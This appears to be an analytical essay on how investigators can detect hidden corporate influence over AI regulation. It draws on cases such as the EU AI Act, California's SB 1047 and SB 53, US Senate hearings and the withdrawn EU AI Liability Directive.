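Reading more news reports doesn't remove the bias. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorted industry influence into 27 mechanisms and looked for them in 100 news stories. The stories appeared around the EU trilogues and three international AI summits, and the paper found 249 cases in them, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Those cases are useful evidence of which tactics journalists notice, but they can't include favours that no journalist heard about.

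### What public attention does to business power

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper wrote the best-known account of when business wins without a fight, *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can lead to job losses, but the public rarely thinks about the rules, so politicians mostly leave them to organised managers. Culpepper attributes the managers' success to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, not campaign donations. In the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, he sums up the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much voters care about an issue.

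*Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, gives the example of the accounting firms in the Enron scandal. Their conflicts of interest were a boring technical subject until Enron collapsed, after which quiet lobbying could no longer control the outcome.

For AI, the theory predicts that companies did better before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 than after it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models fit this prediction, since lawmakers agreed on binding duties only after ChatGPT appeared. But ChatGPT also changed the technology that officials had to regulate, so they might have written stricter rules even if voters had paid no attention.

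Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (2024), arguing that ChatGPT's popularity helped to concentrate power in the largest technology companies. They start from political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political mood come together, and argue that big companies can now act on all three at once. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), they develop this into an "ideal type", which is more a way to describe companies' power than a test of it.

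The two accounts may be about different kinds of attention. Voters angry about layoffs or fraud make politicians wary of business, while voters impressed by a new product may make politicians want to be seen with its makers. The National University of Singapore's *Big tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules* reports that Khanal's team found fewer clashes between companies and governments than they had expected. That could be because the companies were getting their way, or because governments wanted the same growth.

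SB 1047 is an awkward case for Culpepper, since Newsom vetoed it after a summer of intense publicity. Culpepper could reply that attention reduces business's advantage without eliminating it. I think a better reply is that attention to a law rarely extends to all its clauses, and that companies may do best on the clauses nobody is watching, even when the law is famous. Amendments that few people followed removed the outside audits from SB 53, and the whistleblower protections disappeared from the EU's Code of Practice after the last draft that outsiders could see. AI was already a major political issue when Mark Zuckerberg drafted the White House accord, but hardly anyone saw the text before Trump's guests signed it.

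To test this, an investigator has to measure attention to a clause separately from the result, for example by counting the news stories that mentioned it in the month before the decision. Otherwise the investigator may call a clause obscure because the company won it.

Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) concludes that backroom deals have survived populism, even though populist politicians attack experts and elites and business associations have split over issues such as trade. It also concludes that single companies now matter more and that governments can play divided companies off against each other. After the financial crisis, for example, large British banks stopped defending their common interests once harsh reforms looked certain, and each fought for itself. Culpepper also thinks business has learned to fight more of its battles in public. On that view, the $79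 million that AI super PACs spent in 2026 may be a sign that quieter methods had stopped working.

### Look for proposals that nobody introduced

An idea usually leaves traces before it becomes a bill, such as a question in an official consultation, model text from a think tank, or a leaked draft. An investigator can list every option officials considered at the start, see which ones never reached a formal proposal, and ask who dropped each one and when.

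One example comes from the EU's AI Act, before there was a draft to fight over. In 2018 the Commission set up a group of 56 experts to write ethical guidelines for AI. According to *Innovation or irrelevance*, a report by SOMO, a Dutch research group that campaigns against corporate power, 37 of them represented the technology industry, and nine of the academics and civil society members had funding ties to the largest companies. SOMO believes this is why the Commission later regulated AI through product-safety law, leaving many details to private standards bodies, instead of basing the law on fundamental rights.

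The membership figures are good evidence that industry had access at a very early stage, but much weaker evidence that it determined the Commission's approach. The EU had used technical standards to regulate products for decades, and officials might have chosen the same model if the group had included no industry members. Early Commission papers could distinguish between the two explanations. SOMO's would be much stronger if the papers showed that officials drafted a rights-based alternative and dropped it after the industry members objected.

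AI policy experts think this stage matters most. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. The table shows in how many interviews experts identified each channel of industry influence on US policy.

| Channel | Interviews | What companies do |
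|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby through meetings, dinners and events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund researchers and influence what they study |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold or select what officials learn |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for technical or social standing |
| Media capture | 7 | Pay for or influence coverage |
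| Donations and gifts | 4 | Give money, trips or speaking invitations |

These numbers measure opinion. Interviewees were shown a list of mechanisms and asked which were most relevant, so a channel that sounds plausible may have scored higher than one that works. None of them was working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts were worried about industry's influence but did not think industry had already captured US policy. The low score for donations agrees with Culpepper, although the interviews predate the AI super PACs.

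The most useful part of the study is its description of how agenda-setting works. Experts pointed to the safety policy Anthropic published in 2023 and the voluntary commitments companies made at the White House that year. Such promises can become the starting point for a law. A former congressional staffer added that a large company may want its existing practices in law because its competitors would then have to match them. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, fits this description well, but that doesn't show Anthropic thought of the rule first.

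### Compare drafts with company papers

An investigator with several drafts can mark each clause that changed and search earlier papers from companies, campaigners, academics and officials for requests to make that change. The most useful matches are in unusual wording, such as the sentence about discrimination that Google and Microsoft both used.

The investigator also needs to count the requests that failed. If a company got 5 of the 20 changes it asked for, that is less impressive if a small charity with no lobbyists also got a quarter of what it asked for.

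US agencies make the comparison easier because they must publish most of the comments they receive on proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It studies "information capture", the idea that well-funded companies gain control over regulators by supplying large amounts of technical material. If companies did this through public comments, theirs should contain the most evidence.

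Comments from businesses contained less cited evidence than those from any other kind of organisation. For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Just 38 commenters accounted for 55 percent of all citations to commenters' own work, but 13 of them were civil society groups and only 10 were businesses.

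This counts against one account of hidden influence, but industry might still have had the upper hand in other ways. Companies may save their evidence for private meetings or leave part of the work to trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. The study doesn't measure what regulators did with the comments. It includes only requests that led to a government response such as a report or guidance, so proposals that agencies quietly abandoned are missing from this sample too.

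Even a regulator's direct reply to a comment may not show influence. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often mention comments to protect themselves in court.

### Use calendars, budgets and records requests

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million to influence the EU's technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO. In the first half of that year, large technology companies averaged more than one meeting per working day with senior Commission staff, most often about AI, and about two with members of the European Parliament.

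These figures, like the lobbying totals in California, cover too many rules to show influence over any one of them. A change in the pattern is more informative, for example when a company that rarely meets an official meets her four times in the two weeks before a clause is removed.

SOMO's counts are also more reliable than its conclusions. It says that the French, German and Italian plan for self-regulation through codes of conduct prevailed in the final AI Act, but the Act contains binding duties and fines.

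Some contacts never appear in a register. In September 2021, while the EU was negotiating its Digital Markets Act, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank that Apple funds, invited the EU's justice commissioner to an off-the-record dinner discussion with Apple. SOMO reports that no notes exist. The think tank confirmed the event and said it had wanted to bring together policymakers, industry leaders and experts. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described American dinners where the hosts stretched gift limits as far as they could.

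When a meeting has no minutes, an investigator can request related documents, such as the invitation, the staff briefing and any follow-up email. It also helps to ask more than one government. Position papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU member states became public because Sweden released its copies. California exempts the governor's correspondence from records requests, but an agency in another state that received the same company paper may have to release it.

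### Find officials who expected a reaction

When an official drops an idea because he expects trouble, the best evidence is his own account, preferably in a memo from the time that lists the options and the reasons for rejecting them. Officials who have left office may speak more openly, but they also have reputations to protect and may blame industry opposition for their own failure to try.

In the debate over the EU's Digital Services Act, civil society groups and some members of the European Parliament wanted to ban advertising based on tracking people across the internet. SOMO says that policymakers gave up on a full ban because they feared being called hostile to innovation and small businesses. Several groups that claimed to speak for small businesses had received money from the large technology companies.

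One such group, the Connected Commerce Council, had sent members of the Parliament voting recommendations on the related Digital Markets Act that listed small companies as signatories. When journalists contacted the companies, most didn't remember signing. The council told SOMO that it discloses its partnership with Google and helps small businesses engage with policymakers.

This account names a specific fear and explains how companies could have created it. A statement from a legislator who dropped the ban out of that fear would make the account much stronger. Without one, it is hard to rule out that some legislators accepted the argument that small businesses needed targeted advertising.

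A threat can also influence legislators without naming any of them. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If the announcement frightened legislators, the number of AI bills introduced by those facing close elections should have fallen more from the year before than the number introduced by those with safe seats. If both groups introduced as many as before, the threat probably did little.

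### Trace shared assumptions back to their source

Influence over beliefs is the hardest kind to find, because the people under it feel that they are deciding freely. In 15 hours of testimony from the six Senate hearings on AI oversight, Leach identified three assumptions that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with the country's values. (Leach puts industry's share at ten of sixteen participants, which doesn't match the total of 21 witnesses, so the exact proportion is unclear.)

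The order of the hearings allows a rough test of influence. In the first hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that current systems could not. In the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed both among the technology's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat. This is what one would expect if Blumenthal had picked up the claim from Altman.

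In another of the examples, an Nvidia executive, William Dally, told the third hearing that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker had used the same image in the first hearing, so he can't have learned it from Dally's testimony. He may have heard it from someone else in the industry, or he may just have used a common cliché.

Belief in AI's benefits also extended beyond the companies. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, told senators that the technology could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Blumenthal shared the industry's assumptions, but that didn't make him its ally, since by 2026 he and Josh Hawley were demanding a vote on their own AI bill. The most helpful evidence would be what each senator said about AI before the hearings and before meeting any company. If the senators who attended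 moved towards the witnesses' views and colleagues who didn't attend kept their own, the case for influence would be fairly strong.

### Compare bills that drew little attention

Comparing a famous bill with an obscure one can show whether attention made a difference, as long as the two are similar in other ways. Two bills from California's 2024 session are not similar enough. SB 1047 was in the news all summer and passed both houses, while the bill against AI discrimination got less coverage and its author withdrew it. These outcomes fit Culpepper's theory, but the discrimination bill also threatened many more businesses, which explains the difference just as well.

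Clauses within one bill make better pairs because they share a governor, a legislature and most of the lobbyists. One researcher could rate how much attention each clause received without knowing what happened to it, while another recorded whether the companies got what they wanted.

Suppose a researcher found that companies had won on 8 of 10 obscure clauses and 4 of 10 prominent ones. If attention made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear by chance about one time in six. The researcher would need several bills to draw a confident conclusion, and would still have to ask whether the obscure clauses were obscure because nobody objected to changing them.

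### The objection that hidden influence can explain anything

The main objection to this kind of research is that no evidence could count against its claims. Researchers can treat lobbying as proof of a company's power, and the absence of lobbying as proof that the company is too powerful to need it. If officials adopt a strict rule, researchers can say the company secretly wanted it to keep out smaller competitors.

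Bayes' theorem shows what is wrong with this reasoning. Officials say nothing about most of the rules they could propose. If the probability that they say nothing about a certain rule is 0.9 whether or not a company has power over them, the likelihood ratio is 1, and their silence is no evidence either way.

A claim of hidden influence should therefore meet three conditions. It has to name the mechanism, such as a dinner, a threat to leave or a draft that a company supplied. Wei and colleagues' definition of regulatory capture requires industry to have influenced policymakers "through particular mechanisms". Tran and colleagues repeat a related warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule matching a group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

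A claim of influence also needs evidence that the people who gave way would otherwise have pursued something else. A minister who proposed a rule and then abandoned it easily meets this condition, but one who never showed any interest in the rule does not, even if a campaigner thinks she should have wanted it.

Finally, the evidence must come from a test that could have given the opposite result. The study of public comments meets this condition because it could have found that companies supplied more evidence than everyone else, but it did not.

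These conditions also help with disputes about money. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, told SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without technology companies' money. SOMO replied that companies fund such groups because the analysis will mostly support them. Both could be right, because, as a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues, companies can support people who already agree with them and don't need to pay anyone to change their mind. The claim to test is then that the money got one opinion heard more often. An investigator could test it by comparing how often legislators hear from funded and unfunded groups with the same views.

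Some real influence will fail these conditions. For example, they will miss a company that lobbies only by telephone and leaves no witnesses. It seems better to miss a few such cases than to accept a method that finds influence everywhere.

### Companies also know things that officials need

Officials often can't write a workable rule without information from the companies they regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes a scholar who argues that agencies turn to industry experts partly because they lack the expertise and resources to regulate new technologies themselves. Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

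If a regulator changes a rule after a company shows that the original test doesn't work, the company has influenced the outcome, and the rule may be better for it. Similarly, the argument for flexibility that Dragoș Tudorache credited to American companies was true and also suited them.

Helpful information is often hard to separate from points that serve a company's interests. A former staffer told Wei and colleagues about a congressional hearing at which former officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that fitted the company's goals. An investigator can ask whether experts with no stake in the company would confirm the information, and whether the company also disclosed facts that hurt its case. Several of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed complained that AI developers hold back important facts. One noted that OpenAI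 had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

Under Wei and colleagues' definition, influence counts as capture only if the outcome is against the public interest. Their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation, so two people can agree that a company removed a clause but disagree about whether this was capture.

People also draw opposite lessons from regulatory capture. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson argues for fewer new technology laws, partly because large companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Dickinson's advice makes sense if large companies mainly want complicated rules that burden their smaller competitors, but if they mainly want to avoid regulation, following it would give them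 what they lobbied for.

### A liability law that never reached a vote

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement. Neither the full Parliament nor the Council had voted on it, and the withdrawal attracted far less attention than the AI Act had.

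The outcome to explain is the withdrawal, and the baseline is the 2022 proposal. The Commission wanted such a law in 2022, so the case meets the condition that somebody would otherwise have pursued it. AI developers also had a motive to stop it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who accept oversight by private certifiers should get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. That protection would be a weak incentive if developers weren't worried about liability.

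There are at least three rival explanations. National governments may have opposed the directive. Officials may have thought it unnecessary after the EU updated its general product liability law in 2024 to cover software. Or a new Commission that had promised simpler rules may have wanted to clear away stalled proposals.

The Commission's stated reason hardly helps to choose between these explanations, because officials would probably have said that they foresaw no agreement even if companies had persuaded them to drop the directive. US Vice President JD Vance's speech attacking European regulation is a popular explanation, but it can't have caused the decision. He gave it in Paris on 11 February, the same day that the Commission adopted its list of withdrawals, which officials must have prepared earlier. Private American pressure in the preceding weeks could have influenced the decision.

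Technology companies may have exerted influence through Mario Draghi's September 2024 report on European competitiveness, which criticised over-regulation. SOMO says that he heard from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other technology companies while writing it, but from only one consumer organisation. The report encouraged the Commission to simplify its rules, and the Commission withdrew the liability proposal five months later. But Draghi's main example in this field was the AI Act, which the Commission kept. If his report caused the withdrawal, officials' papers from that winter would probably connect it to the liability proposal.

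The Council's internal papers from 2023 and 2024 would be a good place to start. If several governments had already said they would block the directive, companies' lobbying of the Commission probably mattered little, though those governments may have heard from companies first. Earlier drafts of the withdrawal list would be more useful. If the directive was missing from the list in December and appeared in January, just after trade associations had asked the Commission to withdraw it, the case for their influence would be much stronger. If it was already on the first draft before they asked, it would probably have been withdrawn anyway.
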